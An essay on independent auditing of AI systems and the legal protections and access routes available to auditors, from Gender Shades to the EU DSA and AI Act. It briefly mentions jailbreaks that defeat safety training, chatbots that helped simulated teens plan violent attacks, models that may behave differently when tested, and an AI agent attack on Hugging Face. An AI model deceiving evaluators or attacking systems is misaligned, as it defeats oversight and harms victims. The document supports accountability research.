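The published account also includes what worked, such as ChatGPT's refusal of sexual role-play. Some of its criticisms are easy for anyone to check, such as the finding that a teenager could get around a parent's homework restrictions by deleting the "@study" prefix that ChatGPT added to each prompt. The overall rating, "Unacceptable Risk", is a judgement about how much failure parents should tolerate, and readers can accept the measurements without agreeing with that judgement.

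Common Sense Media receives money from OpenAI and other companies whose products it evaluates, and it discloses industry funding on its *Youth AI Safety Institute* page. The harsh rating suggests that OpenAI's money did not make this evaluation more lenient, but readers should still know about the funding.

### Gender Shades and the companies it named

The best evidence that uninvited audits can change what companies do is now quite old. In 2017, Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru tested software from Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Face++ that guesses from a photograph whether a person is male or female. They needed only the access that any customer had.

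*Gender Shades* (Buolamwini and Gebru, 2018) tested three commercial gender classifiers on a new set of photographs, because existing test sets consisted mostly of light-skinned people. The photographs showed 1,270 members of parliament from three African and three European countries, and a dermatologist made the final decision on their skin types. The classifiers were wrong 6% to 12% of the time overall, but 20.8% to 34.7% of the time for darker-skinned women and at most 0.8% of the time for lighter-skinned men.

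The European photographs were generally better quality, which might have explained the gap. To check this, the two researchers separately analyzed the photographs of South Africa's parliament, which were consistent and high-resolution and showed people with a wide range of skin types. Microsoft's software correctly classified all the men and lighter-skinned women in this group but misclassified 23.8% of the darker-skinned women.

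The companies received the paper, with their names removed, about seven weeks before the results became public. *Actionable Auditing* (Raji and Buolamwini, 2019) repeated the test in August 2018 on new versions of the three products, and also tested Amazon and Kairos, which the first audit had not named.

| Company | Named in the first audit? | Error on darker-skinned women, 2017 | Error on darker-skinned women, August 2018 |
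| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Microsoft | Yes | 20.8% | 1.5% |
| Face++ | Yes | 34.5% | 4.1% |
| IBM | Yes | 34.7% | 17.0% |
| Kairos | No | Not tested | 22.5% |
| Amazon | No | Not tested | 31.4% |

The improvements are too large to be chance. The sample included about 270 darker-skinned women, which gives IBM's first result a margin of error of roughly 6 percentage points. IBM's error rate for this group fell by nearly 18 points. All three companies named in the audit released new versions within seven months of it. IBM and Microsoft referred to *Gender Shades* when they announced theirs, which is fairly direct evidence that the audit influenced them.

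The comparison with the unnamed companies is weaker than it looks because nobody had measured Amazon or Kairos in 2017, so they may have improved too, from a worse starting point. The researchers also didn't choose the named companies at random. Still, Amazon made about as many errors in 2018 as IBM and Face++ had a year earlier, which would be unlikely if better technology had improved the whole industry.

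IBM also published its own error rate for darker-skinned women, which was much lower, at 3.5%. It had replicated the test but counted only the answers to which its software assigned more than 99% confidence, whereas the auditors counted every answer. Both figures could be correct, but a customer who uses all the software's answers would see an error rate closer to 17%.

The follow-up did not show that the companies had fixed the wider problem. *Saving Face* (2020) found that Amazon and Microsoft had their smallest gaps between groups in gender classification, the task on which auditors had publicly tested them. Companies may therefore fix what an audit measures and leave related faults. An auditor can partly counter this by keeping some test material secret and adding a related task when repeating the audit.

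### Journalists and campaigners test chatbots

Chatbots are harder to audit than face classifiers, because people can ask them anything and many answers are not simply right or wrong. In October 2025, the European Broadcasting Union published *News Integrity in AI Assistants*. For the study, journalists from 22 public broadcasters in 18 countries, working in 14 languages, judged how ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity answered questions about the news. According to the German broadcaster DW, which took part, almost half the answers had at least one significant problem, 31% had serious problems with sources, and 20% contained major factual errors.

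MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *AI Chatbots Get Nearly Half of News Content Wrong, Study Finds* describes the later study's result as a slight improvement on a BBC study from February 2025, in which more than half of the answers had significant problems. The two studies are only roughly comparable, because the later one covered many more countries and languages. Journalists are well qualified to spot a misquoted article, but broadcasters compete with chatbots for audiences, so it would help if people with no stake in the outcome regraded a sample of the answers.

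In another test, CCDH worked with CNN to see whether ten chatbots would help users plan violent attacks. Engadget's *Most AI chatbots will help users plan violent attacks, study finds* reports that researchers posed as 13-year-old boys, using accounts based in the US and Ireland. Their prompts included clues about the user's intentions. Eight of the ten chatbots helped in more than half of their responses, according to ASIS International, an association of security professionals. Perplexity helped in all of its responses and Meta AI in 97%. Anthropic's Claude discouraged the user in 76% of its responses.

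Testing ten products on the same requests makes it harder for a company to argue that nobody could do better. Better Internet for Kids (2026), an EU website, draws this conclusion from Claude's refusals. But a chatbot that refused everything would get a perfect score on a test with only dangerous requests. Auditors should therefore include innocent questions that look similar, such as a pupil asking for a map of the school, to test whether a product can tell the two kinds apart.

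Auditors working without permission also publish favorable results. The American broadcaster NPR worked with NewsGuard, a company that tracks misinformation, on *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026) and found that chatbots did surprisingly well. The journalists also compared the chatbots with web search, which earlier audits of similar claims had not done. Such a comparison is often more useful than a failure rate alone, because people who stop using a chatbot will look for information elsewhere.

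### Why only some audits have consequences

In *AI auditing* (2024), Birhane, Steed and colleagues tried to find out which audits lead to accountability. They collected 341 academic audit papers published from 2018 to 2022, mostly from computing conferences. They also reviewed selected work by journalists, civil society groups, government bodies, law firms and consultancies, along with reports that companies had commissioned on themselves.

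Academic auditors mostly focused on measurement. About a third of the abstracts of papers on particular products or models mentioned bias, but only 14% mentioned accountability. These researchers rarely demanded a specific change, and many worked with large technology companies on those companies' own systems. The effects of this work were often unclear, although Birhane and colleagues count *Gender Shades* among the exceptions.

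Journalists had the most impact of any group in the review. Investigations by ProPublica and The Markup led to a settlement that made Facebook stop using an advertising tool for housing, and to the end of a liver transplant algorithm that favoured rich, urban patients. Campaigners often got results through the courts. For example, the American Civil Liberties Union won an injunction against welfare cuts that an algorithm had set for people with developmental disabilities in Idaho. Regulators can impose penalties themselves, as the UK's Information Commissioner did when it fined TikTok £12.7 million for misusing children's data.

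Birhane and colleagues conclude that an audit's purpose, target and communication usually matter more than the details of its technical evaluation. Effective auditors tend to name a company, ask for something specific, work with the people harmed and give the findings to someone who can act on them. HireVue, which sells automated job interviews, announced changes to its product after an audit it had commissioned, but only once a campaign group had filed a complaint with the US Federal Trade Commission.

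The review is better evidence about how successful audits work than about how often audits succeed, so I would treat its ranking of professions cautiously. It examined two of the most prominent news organisations doing this work and six prominent civil society groups, but hundreds of academic papers, most of them little known. A random sample of newspaper investigations would probably contain many that changed nothing. Academic work can also take years to have an effect, and journalists may then get the credit for a story built on it.

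*Can AI be Accountable?* (2025) discusses an earlier warning that audits can do harm through audit-washing, in which a powerful organisation uses an audit to look accountable without becoming so. Uninvited audits are less prone to this because the company doesn't commission them, though it can still advertise a favourable result.

### What a careful auditor can and cannot fix

Developers can change a chatbot at any time without telling its users. If an auditor tests one product in March and its rival in April, any difference between them may be partly due to when they were tested. Testing them on the same days, in random order, removes most of this problem. It also helps to record the date, settings and displayed model version with each answer, and to repeat a fixed set of prompts throughout the audit. If the answers to those prompts suddenly shift, the product has probably changed. Once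 a company withdraws a version, outsiders usually can't test it again, so the saved answers may be the only evidence left.

The version an auditor tests may also differ from the one people use. CCDH could collect many answers quickly through the API, but a company may add filters, age checks or standing instructions to its app. In *Online Harms AI Audit*, Steel, Owen and Bridgman (2026) tested both the API and the web version of four chatbots, in English and French, against six categories of harm in a proposed Canadian law. In *DSA, AIA, and LLMs*, Stanusch, Çetin and colleagues (2025) also compared chatbots' answers about elections across languages and interfaces. An auditor making a claim about a consumer product should test at least a sample through the product itself.

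Difficult prompts help auditors find failures, but they are a poor basis for estimating how common those failures are. CCDH's 53% rate of harmful answers applies only to its own prompts about risky subjects. If one conversation in a thousand resembled those prompts, harmful answers would appear in about 5 of every 10,000 conversations, which could still affect a great many people. Donated chats can make the prompts more realistic, but only the developer's logs can show how often people have such conversations. An outsider should therefore report only the failure rate for a defined set of requests.

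Companies will dispute the method whatever the auditor does. Writing down the pass mark before the test makes it harder to accuse the auditor of choosing a standard to fit the results. At least two people should grade the answers without knowing which product produced them, and the auditor should publish how often they disagreed. Publishing most of the prompts and answers lets others repeat the work, and the auditor can later use the rest to check whether the company fixed the fault or only the published examples. These steps don't settle disagreements about values, such as how many false alarms parents should accept to catch one real emergency.

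A system may also behave differently when someone is testing it. Vadlamani and colleagues cite Volkswagen, which built cars that ran more cleanly during emissions tests. A developer could similarly give special treatment to accounts it recognises as an auditor's, and a model might respond differently to artificial conversations even if nobody planned it. Auditors can use ordinary accounts on several networks, write as real users do and compare their results with chats that users have donated. If the results match, special treatment is less likely, but outsiders can't rule it out from the answers alone.

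Outsiders cannot directly test a model that a company uses only internally. For example, journalists had no public account they could have used to test the unreleased model behind most of the attack on Hugging Face. Outsiders could study the traces it left on other companies' computers or obtain documents from a whistleblower, but querying ChatGPT would not have shown them how that model behaved.

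## Protecting outside auditors from account bans and lawsuits

An auditor who tests a chatbot without the developer's permission usually has to accept its terms of service to open an account. In early 2024, Longpre and colleagues found that leading AI companies' terms prohibited common kinds of safety research, such as trying to get a model past its safeguards. An auditor who goes ahead may lose the account or face a lawsuit. In the United States, a developer could sue for breach of contract, under the federal Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), which targets hacking, or under section 1201 of the federal Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA), which prohibits breaking digital locks on copyrighted works.

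| Risk | What triggers it | What limits it | What remains dangerous |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Account suspension | A suspected breach of the usage policy | Mostly the company's own rules | The company can act at once, without going to court |
| Breach of contract | Forbidden tests, automated collection, fake accounts | The company must show a loss the law recognises | Courts do enforce terms against scraping and fake profiles |
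| CFAA | Entering a computer system without authorisation | A Supreme Court ruling from 2021 | Carrying on after the company says stop |
| DMCA section 1201 | Bypassing a technical control on access to a work | The Copyright Office's reading from 2024 | Breaking encryption or hacking a login system |

Account suspension is probably the most common of these risks, because it takes the developer almost no effort. Longpre and colleagues knew of suspensions during public interest research at OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and Midjourney. They withheld most of the details to protect the researchers, so outsiders cannot judge whether the companies had good reasons. Losing an account can also stop a researcher's other projects that depend on the same model.

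### When breaking the terms counts as hacking

The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA) applies to anyone who accesses a computer "without authorization" or "exceeds authorized access". It carries criminal penalties and lets people sue over losses of at least $5,000. Companies used to argue that users lost their authorisation by breaking the terms of service. The Supreme Court weakened that argument in *Van Buren v. United States* (2021). It held that a police officer who took money to look up a licence plate in a police database had not exceeded his authorised access, because he was entitled to use the database, even though his purpose was improper. But the Court did not decide whether a written rule can put part of a system off limits or whether only a technical barrier can.

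An auditor who uses a valid account to ask questions that the terms of service forbid is therefore probably not hacking. A federal court in Washington, D.C., had already ruled similarly in *Sandvig v. Barr* (2020). It held that researchers who wanted to test job sites for discrimination using fake profiles would not commit a crime under the CFAA merely by breaching the sites' terms.

An auditor's legal risk grows once a company has told them to stop. In *Facebook v. Power Ventures* (2016), a federal appeals court held that a firm had violated the CFAA by continuing to access Facebook's computers after Facebook sent it a cease-and-desist letter. An auditor who opens a new account after a ban could face the same argument.

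An auditor who avoids liability under hacking law can still be liable for breach of contract. In *hiQ Labs v. LinkedIn* (2022), the same appeals court found that collecting data from public web pages probably did not violate the CFAA. A lower court later ruled that hiQ had breached LinkedIn's terms by scraping the site and using fake profiles, and hiQ accepted a $500,000 judgment against it.

Since 2022, the Justice Department's policy for federal prosecutors has been that "good-faith security research should not be charged". But the policy does not prevent companies from suing. It is also about security flaws, so it may not cover an auditor who studies racist or inaccurate answers.

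### The petition for a copyright exemption

Every three years, the Librarian of Congress can exempt certain activities from section 1201. In 2023, Jonathan Weiss petitioned for an exemption that would let researchers investigate bias in generative AI. Academic researchers and the Hacking Policy Council, an advocacy group, later supported it. The Librarian refused in October 2024 on the US Copyright Office's recommendation. IPWatchdog's *Copyright Office Denies Proposed AI Security Research Exemption in Triennial Rulemaking* (2024) quotes Suzy Wilson of the Copyright Office as saying the research "simply is not within the scope of 1201".

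Although the request was refused, the reasons for the refusal helped researchers. Section 1201 protects a technical measure only if people normally need to apply information, such as a password, or a process or treatment, to get access to the work. The U.S. Copyright Office's *Section 1201 Rulemaking* (2024) applied this test to three obstacles that researchers had described.

- **Accounts.** A login system does control access, but most of the district courts that have considered the question have held that using valid credentials does not circumvent it, even without permission. A researcher who opens a second account after a ban is therefore outside section 1201.
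- **Rate limits.** These require users to refrain from sending too many queries, so nobody has to apply information to get past them. Software that waits longer after each error is closer to obeying the limit than to evading it, and OpenAI's own documentation explained how to do this.
- **Safeguards.** An almost unlimited variety of prompts will get an answer from a chatbot, so its filters and safety training do not lock people out of it. The system also appears to process a jailbreak prompt in the same way as any other prompt.

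NTIA, which advises the Copyright Office on these exemptions, disagreed on one point. It thought a researcher who used a jailbreak to extract a model's hidden system prompt would be circumventing a technical measure, and it supported an exemption.

The office also doubted that section 1201 had deterred anyone. One team had left Baidu's chatbot Ernie out of its main study partly because repeated jailbreak attempts led to account suspensions. Ernie's exclusion was evidence that bans obstruct research, but the team did not mention fear of copyright law. The office added that an exemption could do harm by implying that researchers it did not cover were breaking the law when they probably were not.

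In the Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *A Partial Win for AI Red Teaming from the Copyright Office*, Harley Geiger and Tanvi Chopra argue that researchers can now cite this reasoning if a company threatens them under section 1201. Geiger had argued for the exemption for the Hacking Policy Council, so he had some reason to present the outcome as a partial win. Their reading is still fair, though a judge could disagree with the Copyright Office. Geiger and Chopra also warn that breaking encryption to study something other than security probably remains illegal.

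The U.S. Copyright Office's *Tenth Triennial Section 1201 Proceeding, 2027 Cycle* (2026) groups the exemptions proposed in the new round into ten classes, with the first comments due on 7 December 2026. Any exemptions will run from October 2027. Even a broad exemption for AI research would not stop a developer from closing an auditor's account.

### Two disputes over social media research

Facebook's dispute with New York University shows that a company can hinder outside research without suing. The university's Ad Observatory studied political advertising with a browser extension that volunteers installed. The extension copied the ads they saw on Facebook and information about why Facebook had shown them those ads. Facebook sent the researchers a cease-and-desist letter in October 2020, but they carried on. In August 2021, Facebook disabled their accounts, which also cut off their access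 to other Facebook data.

Facebook said the extension collected information about people who had not agreed to it, and cited its privacy obligations under an order from the Federal Trade Commission (FTC). The researchers replied that these people were advertisers, whose ads were already public. An FTC official then wrote to Facebook that the order did not prevent it from making exceptions for good-faith research in the public interest, and Facebook conceded that the order had not forced it to suspend the accounts. Facebook never sued, so no judge ruled on whether the privacy concern was justified, and the researchers had no neutral body to appeal to.

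In July 2023, X, formerly Twitter, sued CCDH, the campaign group that later tested ChatGPT. CCDH had published reports on hate speech and misinformation on the platform. X accused it of scraping the site in breach of the terms of service and of using someone else's login to reach X's data on Brandwatch, a social media analysis service. X sought millions of dollars for advertising it said it had lost because of the reports.

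A federal judge in California dismissed the case on 25 March 2024. He found that X was trying to punish CCDH for its speech and could not use a contract claim to recover money it lost when advertisers reacted to the reports. The CFAA claim failed because X had not shown the kind of technological harm the law requires. X said it would appeal. The Knight First Amendment Institute and other civil liberties groups had filed a brief arguing that companies should not use contract claims to punish criticism, as the institute describes in *Federal Judge Dismisses Elon Musk’s X Corp.’s Lawsuit Against Nonprofit Researchers*.

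The ruling gives auditors a good defence against claims for reputational harm, but it does not make scraping lawful. If an auditor's queries had overloaded X's servers, X could have claimed the cost of repairing them. A company may also find a court abroad that is more favourable to its case. X has sued Media Matters, another critic, in Ireland, and in December 2025 an American appeals court lifted an order that had blocked that case (Varona, 2025, *X Can Still Sue Media Matters In Ireland, 9th Circ. Rules*).

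A lawsuit can deter research even if it fails. Longpre and colleagues cite a November 2023 Ars Technica report, published four months before the dismissal, headlined "100+ researchers say they stopped studying X, fearing Elon Musk might sue them".

### AI developers and their critics

The best-documented case of an AI company banning an auditor involves Midjourney. Reid Southen, an artist, found that the company's image generator would produce near-copies of copyrighted images from simple prompts. VentureBeat's *Experts call for legal safe harbor* reports that Midjourney suspended his account after he shared examples. He opened two more accounts to finish the project, and Midjourney banned those too without refunding his subscriptions.

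Midjourney also changed its terms to forbid users to "try to violate the intellectual property rights of others" and threatened violators with legal action or a permanent ban. Longpre and colleagues think the change was meant to deter research into copyright. Midjourney presents it in the terms as a rule against infringement, and the Copyright Office noted that the threat of legal action did not single out Southen. Both descriptions could be accurate, since an auditor has to prompt a model for protected images to test whether it copies them.

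The New York Times sued OpenAI for copyright infringement in December 2023 and included examples of ChatGPT reproducing its articles. OpenAI replied in a court filing that the newspaper had paid someone to "hack" its products, using tens of thousands of attempts and deceptive prompts that broke OpenAI's terms of use. The Times answered that it had simply used the product to look for evidence of copying. OpenAI made the hacking accusation while trying to get parts of the case dismissed, and did not sue the newspaper for hacking. The main copyright claims went ahead.

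Critics can also face legal demands in lawsuits between other parties. NBC News reported in October 2025 that OpenAI, as part of its litigation with Elon Musk, had subpoenaed at least seven nonprofits that had criticised it. OpenAI said it wanted to know whether Musk was behind their campaigns. Two of the groups, Encode and The Midas Project, denied that he was. Answering a subpoena can be expensive for a small organisation, and a company that promised not to sue researchers could still subpoena them.

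### The safe harbour proposal

In March 2024, Longpre and colleagues asked AI companies to make two promises to researchers. Stanford HAI's *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research* reports that more than 350 researchers and advocates signed an open letter in support.

Under the legal promise, a company commits not to sue, or threaten to sue, anyone who does good-faith research and follows its published rules. The company would treat the research as authorised under the CFAA, make no claim under the DMCA, and waive any terms of service that would forbid it. If someone else sued the researcher, the company would make it known that the work was done in good faith. This would deal with most civil risks in the United States, but a company can't promise immunity from prosecution. In some places, certain tests are crimes whatever their purpose, such as knowingly prompting an image generator for illegal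 pictures. Longpre and colleagues suggest that governments should protect researchers in such cases.

Under the technical promise, the company would make "all reasonable efforts" not to penalise researchers' accounts, reinstate any it had wrongly suspended, and never restrict research because it might hurt the company's interests. The promise matters because a legal safe harbour alone would have left Southen without an account.

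In return, researchers would have to limit their testing to the systems the rules cover, avoid disrupting the service or harming its users, and promptly report any vulnerabilities. They would usually keep the details confidential for up to 90 days. If they came across someone's private data, they would have to stop testing, report it and delete their copies.

Companies would not be the only judges of who deserves an account. Longpre and colleagues describe two ways to involve outsiders.

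Under the first, a trusted university or nonprofit would approve researchers, use its own keys to give them access to the model, and be responsible for any misuse. A company could still choose only friendly partners, so Longpre and colleagues suggest that the National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource, a US government programme, help select the partners.

The alternative relies on appeals. Researchers would register their project in advance, including their affiliation, account key, timeline and any forbidden subjects they planned to test. If the company's systems flagged an account, staff would check the register before deciding whether to suspend the account. A suspended researcher could appeal, ideally to an independent reviewer, and get a decision within a fixed time, such as 30 days.

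Registration suits a university laboratory better than an adversarial auditor. One suggested criterion is affiliation with a recognised research institution, but Southen is listed among the paper's co-authors without an affiliation. Registering an account key also makes it easy for the developer to give the auditor's account special treatment. An independent body could reduce this problem by holding the register and opening an entry only if the developer flagged that account.

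### What companies have promised so far

OpenAI widened its safe harbour after reading an early draft of the proposal, which is some evidence that the researchers' pressure worked. The table gives the clauses that mattered most in early 2024. Companies can change these terms at any time, so an auditor should save a dated copy of the version in force when the tests begin.

| Company | Decisive wording in early 2024 | What it meant for an auditor |
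| --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI | Covers "model vulnerability research" and "academic model safety research" | Went beyond ordinary security, but left a journalist's position unclear |
| Anthropic, Meta | "reserve final and sole discretion for whether you are acting in good faith" | The company could withdraw protection by deciding that a critic had bad motives |
| Cohere | Adversarial attacks "are allowable, but violative generations must be disclosed here" | Permitted the tests, but required the auditor to report forbidden outputs to Cohere immediately |

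On 20 January 2026, HackerOne (2026), a company that connects organisations with security researchers, announced a more general framework, the Good Faith AI Research Safe Harbor. Johnson (2026) reports in *HackerOne rolls out industry framework to support ‘good faith’ AI research* that it is voluntary and also covers people who study safety and other "unexpected" AI behaviours. According to Help Net Security's *HackerOne extends Safe Harbor protections to AI testing*, organisations that adopt it promise to refrain from legal action, grant "limited exemptions from restrictive terms of service", and support researchers if third parties pursue claims against them.

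These three promises come close to the legal protections that Longpre and colleagues asked for. None expressly guarantees that an account will stay open, although an exemption from the terms might help. The safe harbour covers only AI systems that the adopting organisation owns or controls. An airline that builds a customer service chatbot on a developer's model can authorise tests of the chatbot, but it can't stop the developer from objecting to what the auditor did to the underlying model.

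### Reporting a flaw that affects several developers

A researcher who finds a serious flaw also has to decide whom to tell. Longpre and colleagues found in 2024 that norms for disclosure were unclear, and that some researchers shared sensitive findings only with close contacts. *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (2025), by Longpre, Klyman and colleagues, made three proposals to address this problem.

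Researchers would report flaws in a standard form that lists the system and version, the problem, the steps to reproduce it and the policy it appears to violate. This would help a company sort urgent reports from trivial ones and help an adversarial auditor prove later what the company knew and when.

Traditional disclosure programmes reward people for finding security bugs, such as a way into another user's account. Developers would run broader programmes that also accept reports of discriminatory answers or dangerous advice, and that protect the people who submit them.

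A shared centre would pass reports on to everyone affected, which is useful because a jailbreak that works on one company's model often works on others. In 2023, for example, Andy Zou and colleagues tested strings of seemingly random text that could defeat safety training on ChatGPT, Claude 2 and Google's Bard. Telling only one of those companies would have left the other two exposed, while publishing immediately would have helped attackers against all three.

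Coordination can weaken accountability, because the slowest company could delay publication for everyone. A fixed deadline, after which the researcher may publish whether or not every company has responded, would prevent this. Findings that attackers can't use, such as that a parental alert never arrives, need no delay.

### Access, good faith and false claims

A safe harbour protects people who can already use a model, but it does not give anyone access to weights, training records or unreleased systems. The Copyright Office similarly found that companies' control over closed platforms held research back regardless of section 1201. Longpre and colleagues accept that researchers also need earlier, deeper and cheaper access, but they regard protection from suspension as a precondition, since deeper access is of little use if the company can end it after an unfavourable finding.

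Longpre and colleagues base their definition of good faith on the Justice Department's, under which researchers test a system solely to find or fix flaws, try to avoid harm, and use what they learn mainly to improve security or safety. They extend it to tests for any behaviour that a company's usage policy forbids. Motives are hard to prove and can be mixed, as when a journalist wants both to protect the public and to publish a damaging story. Longpre and colleagues therefore want protection to depend on whether researchers followed the rules. They insist that the company must not have sole discretion to decide this, and that a court should be able to review the researchers' conduct afterwards.

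HackerOne's *Safe Harbor*, which covers its older standard for security research, refers organisations and researchers who disagree about good faith to "common security research best practices". That may work in security, where researchers have argued about these practices for decades, but AI auditors have fewer settled customs. HackerOne also advises researchers to clarify borderline conduct before they start. This is sensible for a bug hunter, but an AI auditor who asked first would alert the developer to the investigation.

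Attackers might claim to be researchers. Longpre and colleagues reply that the legal promise would give attackers no new protection, because it applies only to people who obey the law and the disclosure rules. This is convincing for lawsuits, since a company's terms of service deter few criminals, but less convincing for account suspensions. A suspension stops an attacker immediately, and an attacker whose appeal is wrongly granted can resume.

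Even a fairly accurate appeals process could restore some attackers' accounts and leave some researchers banned. For example, a developer might suspend 10,000 accounts for attempted jailbreaks, 100 of which belong to genuine researchers. All 100 researchers might appeal, along with 2% of the other 9,900 account holders, or 198 people. If the reviewer judges 90% of each group correctly, 90 researchers and about 20 attackers would get their accounts back, and 10 researchers would stay banned. Advance registration would reduce the number of false appeals, because few attackers would have filed a research plan. The developer could also limit restored accounts to the subjects in the plan and monitor them more closely.

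Longpre and colleagues acknowledge that these trade-offs need more empirical study. Developers could supply much of the evidence by publishing how many suspended users claimed to be researchers, how many of them were reinstated, and how many of the reinstated users later misused the model.

Voluntary promises also don't cover companies that refuse to make them. The Federation of American Scientists has published a proposal for Congress to add a safe harbour for generative AI research to the Platform Accountability and Transparency Act, a bill on access to social media data. State lawmakers have mostly focused on developers' duties. *What Ten State AI Bills Mean for Security Research* (2026) reviewed ten state bills on frontier AI in August and found that none had a safe harbour even for security researchers who use AI as a tool.

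## Access required by law

A developer can't lawfully ignore a regulator or court with the power to demand evidence, though it can reject every applicant for access and make no commitments to outside auditors. The law provides four main ways to get access, and they benefit different people.

| Route | Who may ask | What they get | Who may publish |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Regulator inspection | A public authority with legal powers | Documents, answers to questions and sometimes the model itself | The authority, within rules on secrecy |
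| Mandatory audit | An auditor, whom the company usually hires | Whatever the auditor needs to check compliance | Often the company, after redactions |
| Statutory researcher access | Researchers whom a public body has approved | Specified data for one project | The researchers |
| Disclosure in a lawsuit | Either side in the case | Relevant documents, data and sworn testimony | The parties, except for what the judge keeps confidential |

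A regulator can look for problems that nobody outside the company has noticed. The FTC, for example, can order companies to answer detailed questions without first accusing them of anything. In September 2025 it sent such orders to seven companies, including OpenAI and Meta, about chatbots that act as companions to children. A reporter investigating the same chatbots can use the answers only if the FTC publishes them.

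A mandatory audit covers every company the law applies to, whether or not anyone has complained. But if a company chooses and pays its auditor, it has the same influence over the auditor that the Gujarat plants had before researchers changed the rules.

Lawsuits can force the most extensive disclosure. In January 2026 a federal judge upheld an order requiring OpenAI to give The New York Times and other publishers 20 million anonymised ChatGPT conversations as evidence in their copyright case. No research programme has offered a critic anything similar. But courts typically let only lawyers and their experts see such material, so the newspaper's reporters can't search it for stories. Only someone with a legal claim can sue, and a settlement can end the case before any evidence becomes public.

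Duball reports in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that a legal advocacy group and a law firm filed a class action against OpenAI in a California court over the attack on Hugging Face. They allege that the breach violated the state's computer fraud law and that OpenAI cannot use the agents' autonomy as a defence. If the case gets far enough, the plaintiffs could ask for training records, which METR's agreement with OpenAI did not allow its investigators to examine.

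### Raji's proposal

Deborah Raji, one of the researchers behind *Outsider Oversight*, proposed a way to extend official access to outside auditors in 2021. Stanford HAI's *Radical Proposal* (2021) describes its three parts:

- A national incident reporting system would collect reports of harm and help decide which systems to audit first.
- An independent oversight board would certify auditors, set standards and supervise audits.
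- Companies would have to give certified auditors data, with a regulator arranging the access.

For example, if parents reported that a chatbot had failed to alert them to an emergency, the board could make that product a priority. A certified auditor would then get the relevant logs through the regulator, and the company couldn't use its dislike of the auditor's earlier work as a reason to refuse.

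Raji suggested that the FTC could run much of this system. It already had legal access to companies, a database of incidents, a process for vetting auditors and the power to enforce the rules. She conceded that algorithm auditing had no professional code of conduct or standard for a thorough audit, but thought people being harmed could not wait for the field to mature. Five years later, Congress has not enacted any of the three parts.

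Certification would give the board, rather than the developer, the power to exclude critics. This is an improvement, because a board has no product to protect, can publish its criteria and can let rejected applicants appeal. But certification might still exclude journalists and campaign groups, as any accreditation can when its entry requirements favour large firms.

Fixed costs alone could have this effect. If a certificate cost $100,000 a year to maintain, it would add $5,000 to the cost of each audit for a firm that did 20 a year, but $200,000 for a campaign group that did one every two years.

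The board could avoid much of this by certifying people for particular tasks. A reporter who wanted to inspect private conversations would have to show that they could protect those conversations, but would not need to be an accountant. Auditors who use only public products should not need a certificate. Hartmann, Laranjeira de Pereira and colleagues (*Addressing the Regulatory Gap*, 2024) similarly suggest that a "right to scrape" could provide basic access without accreditation. Together with a safe harbour, such access would let a critic whom the board had rejected keep working from outside.

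### How Article 40 works

Article 40 of the EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) is probably the closest existing law to the third part of Raji's proposal. It applies to online platforms and search engines that have at least 45 million monthly users in the EU and that the European Commission has designated as very large. It covers a chatbot only if the Commission has designated the chatbot itself or a service it is part of.

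Researchers who want a platform's internal data go through these steps:

1. **Application.** Researchers describe the project and the data they need. They must belong to a research organisation, be independent of commercial interests, disclose their funding and show that they can keep the data secure. They also promise to publish their results free of charge.
2. **Decision.** Each EU country has a regulator called a Digital Services Coordinator. Researchers can apply through the one in their own country, but the coordinator where the platform has its EU base makes the decision. For many of the largest platforms, that is Ireland's. It generally has 80 working days to decide whether to request the data.
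3. **Request.** If the coordinator approves the project, the researchers become "vetted" for that project only. The coordinator then tells the platform what to provide and by when.
4. **Objection.** The platform has 15 days to ask for changes, on two grounds. Either it does not have the data, or providing it would seriously endanger the security of the service or confidential information such as trade secrets. It must propose another way to meet the request.
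5. **Ruling.** The coordinator has 15 days to rule on the objection. The platform can then ask for mediation.
6. **Publication.** The researchers publish their results. The coordinator can end their access if they stop meeting the conditions, but must first let them respond.

These terms are much closer to accountability access than the terms of the developers' own programmes. The platform doesn't choose the researchers, and it can't object to access or end it because a result is embarrassing. But the research must concern "systemic risks" in the EU, such as threats to elections or children, or how well the platform reduces those risks. A researcher who wants to check a misleading advertisement would have to connect it to such a risk.

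The DSA's affiliation rule requires a research organisation to have research or teaching as its primary goal. Hartmann and colleagues warn that this may exclude NGOs and investigative journalists, who carried out many of the audits that first revealed harm. The preamble mentions civil society organisations that do scientific research, so a campaign group with a serious research unit could argue that it qualifies. An ordinary newsroom would probably need a university partner.

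A separate paragraph of Article 40 lets researchers, expressly including those at nonprofit organisations, use data that is already public on a platform without being vetted. All of these researchers must still meet the conditions on independence, funding and security.

The Commission adopted the detailed rules for vetted access in July 2025, and they took effect on 29 October. Someone who applied that day could have waited until late February 2026 for a decision, and longer if the platform objected. Collecting and analysing the data takes more time, so the first year was likely to produce few finished studies.

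Enforcement of the paragraph on public data produced a result sooner. In October 2025 the Commission issued preliminary findings that Meta and TikTok had made access too burdensome. In December it fined X €120 million for three breaches of the DSA, including obstructing researchers' access to public data. The fine shows that a regulator can punish a platform that won't cooperate, but it came two years after the Commission opened its case against X, a long wait for researchers.

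Article 37 of the DSA also requires platforms to pay for an independent audit every year. Auditors get access to relevant data and premises and can question the company, then issue an opinion that is positive, positive with comments, or negative. After a negative opinion, the platform has a month to adopt the auditor's recommendations or explain what it will do instead. Platforms choose their own auditors, and Hartmann and colleagues note that a firm can work for the same platform for up to ten consecutive years.

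### The gap in the AI Act

Hartmann and colleagues compared the DSA with the European Parliament's draft of the AI Act and found that the draft had no counterpart to the DSA's Article 40. Under the draft, companies would assess many high-risk systems themselves. An approved outside body would assess some, with access to training data and possibly the trained model, but the company could usually choose the body. Researchers and civil society groups would get no right of access. Hartmann and colleagues called for such a right, covering at least high-risk systems, and for the DSA's detailed rules to let NGOs and investigative journalists qualify for access.

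The final AI Act, which came into force in August 2024, requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to test them, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents, but it does not require an outsider to do the testing.

The EU AI Act gives the European Commission's AI Office access to models. The office can demand documents, and if those are not enough, it can evaluate a model through a programming interface or other technical means, including access to its source code. It can also appoint independent experts to carry out the evaluation. Since August 2026, the Commission has been able to fine developers that refuse. An academic could get deep access as one of these experts, but only to answer the Commission's question.

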